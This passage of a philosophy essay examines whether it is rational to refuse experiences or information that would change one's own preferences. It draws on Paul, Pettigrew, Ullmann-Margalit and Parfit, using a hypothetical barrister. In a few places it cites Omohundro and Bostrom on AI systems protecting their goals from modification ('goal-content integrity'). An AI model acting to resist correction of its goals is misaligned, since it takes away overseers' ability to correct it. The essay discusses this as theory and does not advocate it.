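# Transformative experience and refusing knowledge that would change one's own preferences

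## What it means to refuse knowledge that would change what you want

Learning something can change what a person wants as well as what they believe. Someone who foresees such a change can ask whether to go ahead and learn. The question is awkward because people normally decide what to do by consulting their wants, and here those wants are about to change. Philosophers have discussed it mostly through major life choices, such as parenthood, emigration and religious conversion. Theorists of artificial intelligence have asked a closely related question about whether a machine built to pursue a goal would let anything alter that goal.

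In one hypothetical case, a religious farming community invites Judith, a criminal defence barrister, to spend a month with it. Judith lives alone and argues for a living, and she likes both. The community's members own nothing individually, keep silent for most of the day and regard careers as a distraction. Judith thinks their way of life wastes able people. Colleagues would cover her cases, the community would pay her expenses, and she could leave on any day. But she knows of ten earlier visitors much like herself, and seven of them never went home and are happy there. She expects that she would probably stay too, because she would come to love the place. Can it be rational for her to decline?

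Her prediction is plausible. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a Cardiff University blog post on such decisions, cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join, because emigration replaces their whole social environment.

Bardi's research weakens an objection many people will have, which is that refusing is dogmatic because Judith's values should survive a month's exposure to other ones if they deserve keeping. If people drift towards whatever values surround them, then seven conversions out of ten are weak evidence that the community is right. But the same reasoning casts doubt on her current values, which she presumably absorbed from law school and other barristers, so she cannot claim that hers are better tested. She can still ask whether the goals she actually has, wherever they came from, give her a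 reason to stay away. Answering that requires some vocabulary from decision theory.

### Goals, credences and utilities

A preference is a comparison between alternatives. Judith prefers life at the bar to life in the community, meaning that she wants it more and will choose it if she can have either. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Judith's is that accused people get a proper defence. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants as a means, such as Judith's goal of keeping her practice solvent. An agent's credence in a claim is how strongly she believes it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Judith's credence that she would stay in the community if she went is 0.7.

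A utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers it. Suppose Judith gives 50 to her life as it is, 55 to a restful month away followed by a return with her goals intact, and 10 to staying for good. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, and only the relative sizes of the gaps mean anything. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each. For Judith that gives:

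- going: 0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 10 = 23.5
- declining: 50

So she should decline, and she could reach that answer without being nearly certain of conversion. If *p* is her credence that she would stay, going beats declining only if 55(1 − *p*) + 10*p* is greater than 50, which requires *p* to be below one in nine. Even if just two of the ten visitors had stayed, declining would still have the higher expected value, because she stands to gain 5 and to lose 40.

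All these numbers reflect Judith's current preferences. If she stayed in the community, she might come to give it 90 and the bar 20, and be glad that she went. Philosophers disagree about which set of numbers should count. The calculation shows only that refusing is ordinary maximising by her current preferences.

Free information costs nothing to obtain and does not itself alter the outcomes on offer. Trimmer et al., in *Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, consider only information that people could have had at little or no cost, since it is no surprise when someone passes up expensive information. Judith's month is not a clean case of free information, even with her expenses paid, because the company and the routine would help to change her, alongside anything she learned. Suppose instead that the community sends her a memoir that she can read in an evening, and she has good grounds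 to think that it would change her as the month would. Both lives would remain open to her exactly as before, and only her choice between them would differ. In standard models, free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, a result known as Good's theorem, but those models assume that the reader's utility function is the same before and after reading.

### What learning can do to preferences

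Most learning leaves a person's final goals unchanged, even when it changes their plans a great deal. Suppose the memoir mentions that the community shelters people awaiting trial and has nobody to advise them. Judith now wants to go, though yesterday she did not. This is *instrumental revision*, in which new beliefs change a person's preferred means but not their final goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) explains why agents protect their goals, but he limits the argument to final goals and expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns.

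*Value refinement* is finding out more exactly what one's existing values imply. Judith has always said that she values independence, which she took to mean having her own flat and income. Then she reads about people who own nothing and freely contradict their elders, and she realises that she had cared all along about not being told what to think. A friend may think her values have changed, but by her own earlier standards she has corrected a mistake. Bostrom suggests that people are often happy to let their values drift because they do not know precisely what those values are and want their beliefs about them to stay open to correction.

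In *value replacement*, a person acquires new final values that their old values do not imply. By the end of the memoir, Judith wants silence and common worship for their own sake, and the fate of accused strangers no longer moves her. Nothing she cared about before led her to these values. Bostrom gives a gentler example. Someone deciding to have a child may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even though they do not particularly value the future child yet and may not even like children.

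New information can change a person's values or only how she pursues them, depending on how it leads to the new want, and the same fact can do either. Suppose Judith learns that a man whose acquittal she won has since killed someone. She might conclude that the kind of defence she specialises in serves justice less well than she had thought, and move to other legal work, which would be instrumental revision. Or she might stop caring who gets a defence, without having inferred anything from the news. In that case, the fact would have caused her values to change without being a reason for the change.

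Some economists would say that value replacement never happens. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that tastes are stable, and that apparent changes of taste, in fashion or in addiction, come from a constant demand for some underlying good. On this view, Judith always wanted something like fulfilment, which she used to get from trials and now gets from silence. One can usually write down a deeper preference of this kind after the event, but it doesn't describe Judith as she holds the unopened memoir. She would turn down a drug that made her perfectly fulfilled by counting gravel, because she doesn't want fulfilment from just any source. A model that assumes she does will mispredict her present choices.

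### Why only replacement gives a reason to refuse

Goal-preserving refusal means declining information because learning it would lead one to act on different final goals. Instrumental revision is no reason for such a refusal, because the later Judith still pursues what the earlier Judith wanted and knows better how to get it. Value refinement is no reason either, because it brings her actions closer to what she cared about all along. Refusing either kind of learning to protect her present goals would deprive her of help in pursuing them.

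Value replacement is different because the later person uses all their knowledge and skill for a different goal, which in some cases opposes the original one. In a 2008 talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). Judged by the old goal, this agent does more damage than one that had merely lost interest in books, and the more capable it is, the more damage it does.

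Other considerations can outweigh the reason to refuse. If Judith thinks there is a one in twenty chance that she would stay, then by her present numbers she should accept the month. The reason can also disappear, because some people have final goals about their own goals. Bostrom mentions an agent that wants to become the kind of agent motivated by certain values, such as compassion. If Judith wanted most of all to be capable of faith, reading the memoir would serve her present goals, and she should read it.

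People can also prefer not to have the preferences that an experience would give them. In *Big Decisions*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) tells of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had turned into the "boring type" once they had them. He eventually had a child, became boring, and was happy. On Ullmann-Margalit's reading, he did not want the preferences he would have as a parent, but he approved of them once he had them. If he had stayed childless to avoid acquiring those preferences, he would have refused an experience for the same reason that Judith refuses the memoir.

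### Other reasons for not wanting to know

People turn down free information for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with protecting their goals. Someone at risk of an incurable disease may decline a test result out of dread, and expectant parents may ask the doctor not to tell them the child's sex. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, in *Cassandra's Regret*, explain both choices by anticipated regret. Foreknowledge of a death or a divorce would bring bad feelings early, and foreknowledge of something pleasant would spoil the surprise. In both cases people want to avoid the experience of knowing, and the news would not change their final goals.

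Ignorance can also protect a person from other people. A bank clerk may prefer not to know the combination of the safe, because robbers who understand that he does not know it have no reason to threaten him. Learning the combination would not change his goals, but it would put him at risk if others found out that he knew it.

Bostrom notes that formal models never give information a negative value, partly because they make idealising assumptions. They assume that agents do not value knowledge or ignorance for its own sake, and that agents are not transparent to one another. The dreaded test result and the spoiled surprise violate the first assumption, and the safe combination violates the second. Judith's case violates a different assumption, that her utility function will be the same after she has read the memoir.

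A hypothetical guarantee can help distinguish the motives in practice. Suppose Judith were assured that reading the memoir would leave her final goals intact. If she would then read it with interest, her refusal was goal-preserving; if not, she had another motive, which may be fear of the bad news that she has spent twenty years on the wrong things. The same guarantee would not change the minds of the patient, the parents or the clerk. Real refusals probably mix these motives, and a person who says she is protecting her values may be trying to spare her feelings.

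### Two lines of work

Philosophers and AI theorists have approached the problem from largely different starting points. Ullmann-Margalit compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. She thought decision theory fits middle-sized decisions, and that big ones may need separate treatment. She had already written about "big", self-transforming decisions in *Opting* in the mid-1980s. The philosopher L. A. Paul brought such choices to wide attention with her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul is concerned with experiences that both teach people what something is like, when nothing else could have taught them, and change their core preferences; she argues that nobody can work out the value of such an experience beforehand.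 A post on Oxford University Press's blog (2021) adds that anyone can face this predicament in daily life. The AI theorists began with an agent whose goal is given. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification, and Bostrom called an agent's instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals "goal-content integrity". Omohundro was mainly concerned with changes a system might make to its own software, though his arsonist example requires only a suggestion.

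## Experiences whose value cannot be known in advance

Judith may have had no right to give life in the community a utility of 10 in her calculation, since she has never lived in silence or without possessions. If she reached that number by imagining the life and noticing how little it appealed to her, then on L. A. Paul's view it is worthless, as is any other number she could reach the same way.

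### Why picturing the outcome fails

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, sets out the argument for a couple deciding whether to have a first child. They are healthy and can afford one, and they do what guides for prospective parents recommend. They imagine life with a child, compare it with life without one, and pick whichever seems better. Paul argues that they cannot rationally choose either option in this way:

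1. To choose rationally, a person must give each possible outcome a value and a probability, at least roughly, and then take the option with the highest expected value.
2. In some choices, the value of an outcome depends largely on what it would be like for that person to live through it.
3. Nobody can know what certain experiences are like before having them.
4. So nobody can give an outcome of that sort even a rough value beforehand.
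5. So anyone who chooses by picturing such an outcome is not choosing rationally.

The first premise doesn't require much precision, because Paul wants a standard that real people could meet. But it assumes that people work out what to prefer by consulting their values. Many decision theorists reject this assumption, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew explains in *Transformative experience and decision theory*. For them, a utility function only summarises preferences that someone already has, so a couple who simply prefer to have a child can be rational without consulting anything further. Paul's argument doesn't apply to this version of decision theory, but the theory is little help to a couple who don't yet know what they prefer.

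In the second premise, Paul uses "subjective value" to include not only pleasure and pain but also what it is like to have the beliefs, desires and emotions that an outcome brings. She accepts that outcomes have other kinds of value too, and that someone might want a child to pass on their genes. But she argues that the unknown subjective value could be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything known. When little is at stake, the known value can outweigh the unknown. For example, if the Australian tourist board paid foreigners well to try Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, a visitor could rationally eat some for the money. Paul doubts that any known value could outweigh the unknown in this way when the choice is about having a child.

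Paul supports the third premise with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned all the science of colour there. When she walks out and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Jackson was arguing about whether everything is physical, but Paul needs only the lesson that Mary could not have known beforehand what seeing red is like. Mary also could not have known whether red would delight or frighten her. Even if someone had told her it would frighten her, she would not have known how intense the fear would be.

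Mary might guess right, but Paul replies that this wouldn't make her guess rational, because she had no evidence for it. Special rules for choosing under ignorance don't help either. The maximin rule, for example, is to take the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It doesn't require probabilities, but it does require a value for each outcome. A diner who has eaten bad seafood can use the rule to choose the steak, but someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite can't use it to decide whether to try some. Listing "delicious" and "disgusting" as the possible outcomes wouldn't solve this, because she still wouldn't know how good or bad each would be.

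Paul (2015), in *Transformative Choice*, says that people who do not know what parenthood is like cannot rationally choose it based on what they think it would be like. This argument does not apply to people who had children because they needed help on the farm. Paul objects when parents, or people without children, say afterwards that they knew how their choice would turn out, but she does not think they chose wrongly.

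### When the experience changes what one wants

If an infallible adviser confirmed both sets of Judith's numbers, the present ones that favour the bar and the later ones that favour the community, she would have all the values the first premise requires. She still couldn't finish the calculation, because nobody would have told her which set to use.

Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, treats preference change as a separate difficulty. People are supposed to base big decisions on what they care about most, but this advice is ambiguous when the decision changes what they care about. Paul argues that asking which self would be happier does not resolve the ambiguity. Even if everyone who has a frontal lobotomy seems content afterwards, and experts predict that you would be too, that is no reason to have one. If an experience itself makes people glad they had it, their gladness is not independent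 evidence that they chose well.

The lobotomy example shows that later contentment is not enough to justify a choice, but not that it counts for nothing. A lobotomy damages the faculties a patient would use to judge the result, and becoming a parent doesn't obviously do that. Whether the earlier or the later preferences should take priority is a separate dispute, in which Pettigrew proposes giving weight to each.

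### Vegemite, vampires and parenthood

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they could learn only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes their core preferences or their sense of who they are. A transformative experience does both, though some experiences do only one.

Tasting Vegemite for the first time is only epistemically transformative. Being told that it resembles Marmite helps only people who have eaten Marmite, but nobody's final goals are at risk, and anyone who dislikes the taste can eat something else. The philosopher Krister Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, makes a similar point about durian, a fruit on which reports conflict. If nothing else is at stake, curiosity is a good reason to try it.

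The vampire case involves both kinds of transformation. In Paul's (2019) version, from *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Dracula offers you a single, irrevocable chance to become a vampire. You have talked to his followers, who love their lives. A friend who used to find drinking blood disgusting has already converted, and he assures you that you would be very happy, though you would have to become a vampire to understand why. You cannot know beforehand what being a vampire is like, and you can expect to end up wanting things that now revolt you. Your friend's testimony is hard to use because he can't convey the experience, and Dracula's bite may have produced his enthusiasm for it.

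Paul thinks that having a first child is both epistemically and personally transformative for most people, though she grants that some aren't personally transformed. Before the birth, a parent has never seen or touched a newborn child of their own. Mothers also go through large hormonal changes, and fathers go through smaller ones, which babysitting a niece doesn't cause.

Parenthood is the most disputed of the three cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to show that people can know a good deal about it in advance. Elizabeth Harman suggests that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has at least some evidence of what it is like. Nathaniel Sharadin observes that parenthood reliably brings lost sleep and shortage of money, which philosophy graduate students already know well. Amy Kind thinks that a person with a good imagination can extrapolate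 from an afternoon of babysitting. Paul replies to Harman that such a person may have known what parenthood is like, in which case having a child was not transformative for her. This reply protects Paul's argument but makes it unclear how many prospective parents the argument applies to.

In *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate that shares its title with Paul's book, the philosopher Daniel Villiger (2024) reports a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. Paul can rightly say that predicting a feeling is different from knowing what it is like to have it. But her argument also requires that people who lack this knowledge cannot estimate the outcome's value, and the meta-analysis casts doubt on that.

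Judith's month in the community would probably be transformative in both ways. If Paul is right that descriptions cannot teach what an experience is like, Judith cannot learn from the memoir what it is like to live in silence, however well it is written, but reading it could still make her want to live that way. A piece of writing can therefore threaten someone's goals without giving them knowledge of what an experience is like, which is the knowledge that Paul's first difficulty concerns.

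### Choosing whether to find out

Paul proposes that people can still choose rationally if they ask a different question. A couple can ask whether they want to discover what life as parents is like and who they would become by living it, rather than whether they would enjoy it, which they cannot rationally judge in advance. She calls this discovery a revelation. It can be worth having even if the life turns out to be hard, and the couple can know now whether they want it.

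The proposal changes the possible grounds for refusing an experience. In her *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul says that people who rationally refuse parenthood do so because they choose to keep their present lives and selves, at least for the time being, not because they know what being a parent is like. She uses this to defend childless people against the charge that they fail to see what is good for them. They might well be happier as parents, but they can reject that happiness without confusion because it would belong to someone who cares about different things.

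So Judith can't defend her refusal by saying that she would be miserable in the community. She doesn't know what living there is like, and the best evidence she has suggests that she would be happy. She can say that she has no wish to find out, or that she wants to remain someone who cares about the fate of accused people. She could have either reason without the other. If the community could let her think and feel as a convert for one day, then revert completely and keep only the memory, she might accept. That would show that she is curious about the life and is refusing the month to protect her goals. If the offer didn't appeal to her, she may just not be interested.

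Someone might decline to taste Vegemite from lack of interest, but not to protect a final goal, because tasting it threatens none. Refusing an experience to preserve one's goals makes sense only if the experience would be personally transformative, whether or not it would also be epistemically transformative.

Few philosophers have accepted the revelation proposal, and Villiger gives three reasons. First, Paul says that the unknown feel of an outcome could swamp its known value, so she has to explain why it couldn't also swamp the value of discovering that feel. Second, if the value of a discovery lies in how the discovery feels, it can't be known beforehand either, and if it lies elsewhere, it is one more known value that could be swamped. Third, a wish for discovery doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, such as parenthood and the priesthood, because both offer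 discovery.

Bykvist adds that wanting to know what an experience is like sounds like the wrong reason for large choices. Curiosity about the taste explains why someone ate durian, but curiosity about the feeling is a frivolous and self-absorbed explanation for joining a war that may be unjust and may kill other people. He thinks Paul has described a sensible way to choose unfamiliar food in safe surroundings but generalised it too far.

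Most of these objections count more against accepting a transformative experience than against refusing one. Someone who becomes a parent for the sake of discovery stakes other people's lives on her curiosity, which someone who stays as she is does not do. The swamping objection is also weaker against refusal, at least where preferences would change. The joys of vampire life might be overwhelming by a vampire's standards, but a human being can ask why those standards should govern her choice. This reply depends on the claim that present preferences are the right ones to use, which Paul's proposal assumes and does not prove.

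### Averaging over what one does not know

Pettigrew thinks that Paul's first difficulty has an ordinary solution. In decision theory, people who don't know whether it will rain average over both possibilities. If they are also uncertain how much they would value an outcome, they can average over its possible values in the same way.

The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* works through an early version of this reply. It begins with a room where you will either gain or lose £5, and you don't know which. You could describe the utility of entering as unknown, but you could also describe two possible states of the world, each with a known utility, and then you need only a credence in each. If the credences are equal, and gaining £5 matters as much as losing £5, entering has an expected utility of 0, the same as staying out.

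Vegemite resists this treatment at first, because the possible tastes can't all be listed. Someone who has never tasted anything like it can't even entertain some of them. But the possible utilities can be listed, since they are only numbers. The post therefore writes the value of an act *A* as

V(*A*) = Σ *u* × p(my utility for *A* is *u*)

which means: take each utility the act might have for me, multiply it by my credence that this is the right one, and add up the results. Nothing in the sum requires me to know what the act is like.

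The credences come from evidence. Pettigrew imagines a large random survey in which 70% of parents give parenthood a high utility and 30% a low one. Someone who knows nothing else relevant might then have a credence of 0.7 that she would value it highly. Suppose "high" means 80, "low" means 10, and she gives her present life 50. The expected utility of parenthood is then 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59, which is more than 50, so she should become a parent.

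Parents may not be candid, because admitting to regretting one's children is shameful in some societies. The blog post replies that the usual rules for updating credences can allow for this. Suppose a woman has a credence of one half that a friend is content as a parent. She thinks that a contented parent would certainly report contentment, and that half of discontented parents would report it too. When her friend says he is content, her credence that he is should rise to two thirds, so his testimony is still evidence, though weaker than if she could be sure he was honest.

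Paul anticipated models that tolerate vague or missing utilities. She objects that, for parenthood, nobody can reasonably narrow down the range of utilities or their probabilities. If she is right, the formula is correct but useless, because its answer depends on invented numbers. So the disagreement is largely about evidence. Pettigrew seems plainly right about Vegemite. Many people have tried it, they have little motive to lie, and their other preferences have not changed. A dozen friends' reactions are enough for a sensible guess. The evidence about parenthood is poorer, though it is hard to believe that people can learn nothing from it. There would be some evidence even about becoming a vampire, but it would come from vampires, whose preferences have changed.

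### What other people's lives can tell

Paul considers what would happen if people used data instead of imagination to decide whether to have children. She counts parents as lucky if their lives are better than they would have been without children and unlucky if their lives are worse, and she divides the childless in the same way. If lucky parents greatly outnumbered unlucky ones and most childless people were unlucky, it might seem rational to have a child on those grounds alone.

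The studies Paul reviews don't support that. Many found that parents with children at home were less satisfied with their lives on average, and that people who had never had children were about as satisfied as people whose children had grown up and left. One analysis of survey data found no group of parents with higher emotional well-being than non-parents. Psychological results were more mixed, and a 2013 paper reported higher life satisfaction for fathers but not for mothers. Paul calls the evidence controversial. It is also limited here because the surveys compare different people, while her classes depend on how the same person would have fared in the other life.

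But suppose the evidence were good. Sally has always thought a child would make her happy, but she decides against having one because the averages favour childlessness. Anne has always expected to be a wretched mother, but if the averages favoured having children, she would have a child because of them. Paul finds both decisions bizarre because neither woman takes her own feelings into account.

People can look for statistics about people more like themselves, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty that Sarah Moss raises for this. Half of a large group of mothers might call childbirth miraculous, while only a tenth of those who refused an epidural might do so. A woman who intends to refuse one, or isn't sure, can't assume that her own chance is one half. For most transformative experiences, nobody knows which traits make this kind of difference.

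A choice can be rational on very little evidence. According to the encyclopedia, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that they cannot describe. It is rational to look. Rachel McKinnon points out that many trans people suffer severe depression before transitioning and are at risk of suicide. Transition can be rational for them even if they can't tell exactly what it will be like, because the alternative is so bad.

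In these cases people can rank their options without knowing the exact subjective value of either. Villiger's own reply to Paul also doesn't require that knowledge. He doesn't think the known features of an outcome are generally enough, because he accepts that an unknown feeling could outweigh them. He proposes that people reflect on what they have wanted in the past and what they want now, and then consult testimony. Someone who has wanted for years to raise a family, and who learns that people with this wish usually find that parenthood satisfies it, can rank parenthood first without being able to say what it will feel like or how much better it will be than the alternative.

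A ranking helps a great deal when the choice is between one life and another, but it is not enough for a gamble. Judith can't decide whether to go just from the order in which she ranks her three possible outcomes. She also has to know that she stands to gain much less than she could lose. And people whose desires are evenly divided, who are often the ones agonising about having children, may be unable to rank the outcomes.

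### Paul's reply about authenticity

Paul objects that the statistical approach gives up something people want from a big decision. They want to choose "in a way that is true to ourselves", a phrase Pettigrew quotes from her book. For Paul, this means considering the possible futures from one's own point of view and deciding what one prefers. In her view, someone who picks a future based on a survey has handed the decision over, much as if they had obeyed a moral code they did not believe in.

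Pettigrew distinguishes a woman who reads a survey of parents from a man who obeys an alien moral code. The man uses the code's values in place of his own, while the woman uses the survey to find out how she herself would value parenthood. One can tell because she would stop relying on the respondents if she learned that they differed drastically from her in everything else they valued. Someone merely deferring to the majority would have no reason to stop.

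Averaging deals with ignorance of an experience's value, but not with a change in preferences. It works well for Vegemite, because the person who tastes it has the same preferences as the person who read the reviews. It works less well for becoming a vampire, because a survey of vampires gives evidence about the values you would have after being bitten. Pettigrew describes what you are maximising as utility "by my lights", which could refer to the preferences you have now or to those you would have then. Paul similarly objects that vampire testimony applies to the person you would become and not necessarily to you.

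According to Villiger, Paul also concedes that science can stand in for imagination when it predicts the value of an outcome very accurately. Someone can authentically refuse heroin without knowing what taking it is like, because the evidence that it ends badly is so clear. If so, a choice based on good enough evidence can be authentic, and the remaining question is how good the evidence has to be. Villiger notes that nobody has yet satisfactorily defined what authentic choice requires.

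Her reply therefore does not save the claim that rational choice is impossible here. People can form credences about how they would value an unfamiliar life and act on them. But her reply does preserve the point that a person who has read all the surveys, and knows she would probably be glad to have changed, has not learned that she should change. She may understand the forecast and still decline because she does not want to become the person who would be glad.

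### Foreseeing a change one cannot imagine

Someone can know that an experience would change them without knowing what the change would be like. Judith may have no idea how it feels to love silence and still be fairly sure that she would come to love it. Paul sometimes suggests otherwise, as when she says that people can't know whether having a child will be personally transformative for them until they have one. But she also says that it is transformative for most people, and anyone who believes that has reason to assign a probability well above zero to being transformed themselves, which is all that this kind of foresight requires.

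One source of evidence about how an experience will change someone's preferences is what happened to other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew proposes gathering data on how people's preferences change after an experience, just as one would gather data on how much they enjoyed it. Converts who describe what they used to want are especially useful. So is the friend in the vampire thought experiment, whose earlier disgust shows that the bite can overcome such feelings. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project in which Paul and a colleague, Xie, survey expecting parents before and after the birth, partly to learn how having children prompts inner change. Asking beforehand matters because people who have changed may misremember what they used to care about.

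Known causes also give people reason to expect an experience to change them, without relying on anyone's description of how it feels. For example, a person may learn that pregnancy alters hormones, or that emigrants' values drift towards those of their new neighbours.

Moss's difficulty about statistics applies here too. If the three earlier visitors who went home were the only ones who loved their work, Judith's chance of staying may be much lower than 0.7. But she only needs to judge that the chance is above her threshold of one in nine, and she can do that without fine-grained evidence.

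If Judith got the remaining value, the 10, by imagining how the days would feel, Paul's criticism stands. But her final goal is that accused people get a proper defence, and she can see from the outside that people who stay in the community do not defend anyone. To give that life a low value on this ground, she only has to predict what she would do there, which is much easier than predicting what it would be like. Paul could reply that how the life feels might outweigh this consideration. It would do so only if Judith, as she is now, cares more about how her own life feels than about her clients. Bykvist and Stefánsson use the term "texture fetishist" for someone who values outcomes mostly for what living through them is like. If Judith is one, her 10 was a guess, and she has to decide whether she wants to find out what the life is like.

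## Whether present or future preferences should decide

Judith still has to decide whether to go by her present ratings of the two lives or the ones she would give as a convert. Ullmann-Margalit thought that neither the old self nor the new one could certify the choice, for reasons that depend on how she defined a big decision.

### Opting, converting and drifting

Ullmann-Margalit considers only decisions about one's own life, so a judge's death sentence doesn't count, however much hangs on it. Her name for making a big decision is "opting", and she gives it four features:

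- The decision is likely to transform the core of a person's beliefs and desires, and to do so abruptly.
- It is irrevocable, or reversing it would cost too much.
- The person knows that she has a real choice between viable alternatives, and knows that it will transform her for good.
- The life she rejects stays with her as a yardstick for the one she chose.

She suggests that Edward VIII opted when he gave up the British throne for the woman he loved. A death in the family or a military draft can change someone just as much, but she leaves these out because the person did not choose them.

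A person who converts knows that her life is about to change, but she feels compelled and doesn't believe she has a choice. Afterwards she regards her old life as wrong. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy was converting when he went to live as a peasant. A person who drifts knows that she is making decisions but doesn't notice that any of them is big. Ullmann-Margalit cites a study in which lawbreakers often drifted into a life of crime without ever deciding on it.

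Someone's actions alone don't show which of these happened. Gustav Mahler became a Christian to remove an obstacle to his career, which is not a conversion in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. Judith could join the community in any of the three ways. The seven visitors who stayed may have drifted, extending their visits a week at a time.

Judith is opting when she decides whether to open the memoir, because she knows what it will probably do to her. But the change it would probably cause is a conversion. Ullmann-Margalit expects reasons to guide opting, whereas causes and psychological motives typically drive converting. So Judith wants a reason to read or not read a book that won't persuade her by reasons.

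Refusing also has a downside that Judith left out of her first calculation. Ullmann-Margalit observes that someone who turns down a new life may not return to quite the same old one, because they may keep thinking about the alternative they rejected. Judith assigned a value of 50 to life at the bar as it was before she heard from the community. If she spends the next ten years wondering about the memoir, that value should be lower.

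### Why neither self can certify the choice

Ullmann-Margalit calls the beliefs and desires that someone reasons from their "rationality base". This base constantly changes in small ways that decision theory can handle. For example, someone who learns that a bridge is closed can work out a new route from the news and what they already believed. But opting, on Ullmann-Margalit's account, changes how a person assigns values and probabilities in the first place, including what they notice and treat as evidence. She compares this to a gestalt switch, in which the same picture suddenly looks like something else. Before opting, a person can't calculate their new outlook from their old one.

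The old self has to decide using a rationality base that the decision will replace, and the new self knows how things turned out but judges them using the new base. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit asks whether the man who became a boring but happy father chose rightly, and replies with more questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

She denies that the usual standard of optimal choice applies to opting, but she doesn't conclude that people who opt are irrational, since "rational" can also mean reasonable or merely not mad. She tentatively suggests that a reasonable strategy is to break the decision into small, reversible steps. A couple might live together before marrying, and an academic offered a chair in an unfamiliar country might spend a term there first.

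This strategy works when people can still judge each step by standards they would have accepted at the start. It gives Judith little protection. Her month is a trial of this kind, since she may leave on any day, but that freedom won't help her if she stops wanting to leave. If her values shift a little at each step, she could follow the strategy carefully and still end up where a drifter would.

The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem challenges another of Ullmann-Margalit's arguments. According to Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, Ullmann-Margalit compared people's deepest commitments to the axioms of a deductive system, which nobody can justify from within the system. Ben-Menahem replies that people's beliefs and norms are more like scientific theories and lack a deductive structure. Researchers revise theories when the consequences turn out badly, and people likewise find fault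 with their norms when they dislike the results.

That reply is fair and narrows the problem. Judith and the convert would presumably both object to cruelty, so if the community beat its children, both could count that against it. But the two selves' shared values can't settle whether silence matters more than accused strangers, because they share neither of those values.

### Letting present preferences decide

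Many decision theorists see no special puzzle here. In standard decision theory, as Villiger notes, agents base their decisions only on their current preferences. A future self's wishes matter if the agent cares about them now, as most people do to some extent. The main argument for this view is that people often want things that have nothing to do with their own future attitudes. Judith, for example, wants accused people to get a proper defence, whether or not she will still want this in ten years.

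Parfit gives the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes it at length. A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also asks her to promise that she will never consent, even if he begs. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he says, and he asks her to think of her husband as someone else if he ever loses them. In middle age he does ask for her consent, and she refuses.

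Parfit approves of her refusal to break the promise. On his view, personal identity consists in overlapping chains of psychological connections, such as memories, which can be stronger or weaker. When they are weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self much as we speak of two people. Only the person who received a promise can release someone from it, so the later self cannot release her from a promise she made to the young man.

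Beck objects that Parfit also thinks one self can't bind another by a promise. If the young man and the middle-aged man are different selves, the young man has given away land that somebody else was going to inherit. If they are the same self, the middle-aged man can release his wife from her promise. She will have changed over twenty years too, so perhaps the promise no longer binds her. The husband keeps many memories and character traits when he loses his socialism, so he may keep some right to release her. Beck adds that the wife is now a widow if the man she married has in effect died.

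Beck's objections concern who owes what to whom, and they don't remove the young man's reason to sign. He wants the peasants to have the land, and signing makes that more likely. But he can't defend signing by saying that his older self is a stranger, because people aren't normally entitled to give away a stranger's property. A better defense is that he expects to be the same man, and that he cares more about the peasants than about getting what he will want in middle age.

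He uses precommitment, which means binding one's later choices in advance so that a change of preference cannot alter them. He accepts exposure to influences that might change him, but protects the peasants from the result. Judith could try something similar by putting her savings into a trust that pays for defence lawyers, and then reading the memoir. If the trust would do as much for accused people as her career would, she would no longer need to refuse the memoir for their sake. It probably wouldn't, because her main contribution is her own work, and no legal document can make her cross-examine a witness with conviction if her views have changed. Precommitment can replace ignorance when a goal depends on property, but it is much less useful when the goal depends on willing effort.

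On this view, Judith should decline the memoir unless she can protect her clients in some other way or cares more about her future contentment than her numbers reflect. But the view protects whatever values a person happens to have. A sixteen-year-old Judith who cared only about playing in a band could have refused to study law on the same grounds, and would never have come to care about accused strangers.

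Pettigrew worries about this kind of chauvinism in his own case. He thinks something would have gone wrong if he decided against adopting a child merely because a parent's values are far from his present ones. Asking which values he wants to have doesn't help, because those wants would change too. He now wants to value friends above family, but as a parent he would want the reverse.

### Letting future preferences decide

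A simple alternative is to choose whatever one's future self will be happiest to have chosen. That self has to live with the results, often for decades, while the present self will soon be gone. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Erik, who can pay an extra £50 into his pension in return for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but will probably not enjoy it then, so it seems silly for him to pay for it because of his present tastes.

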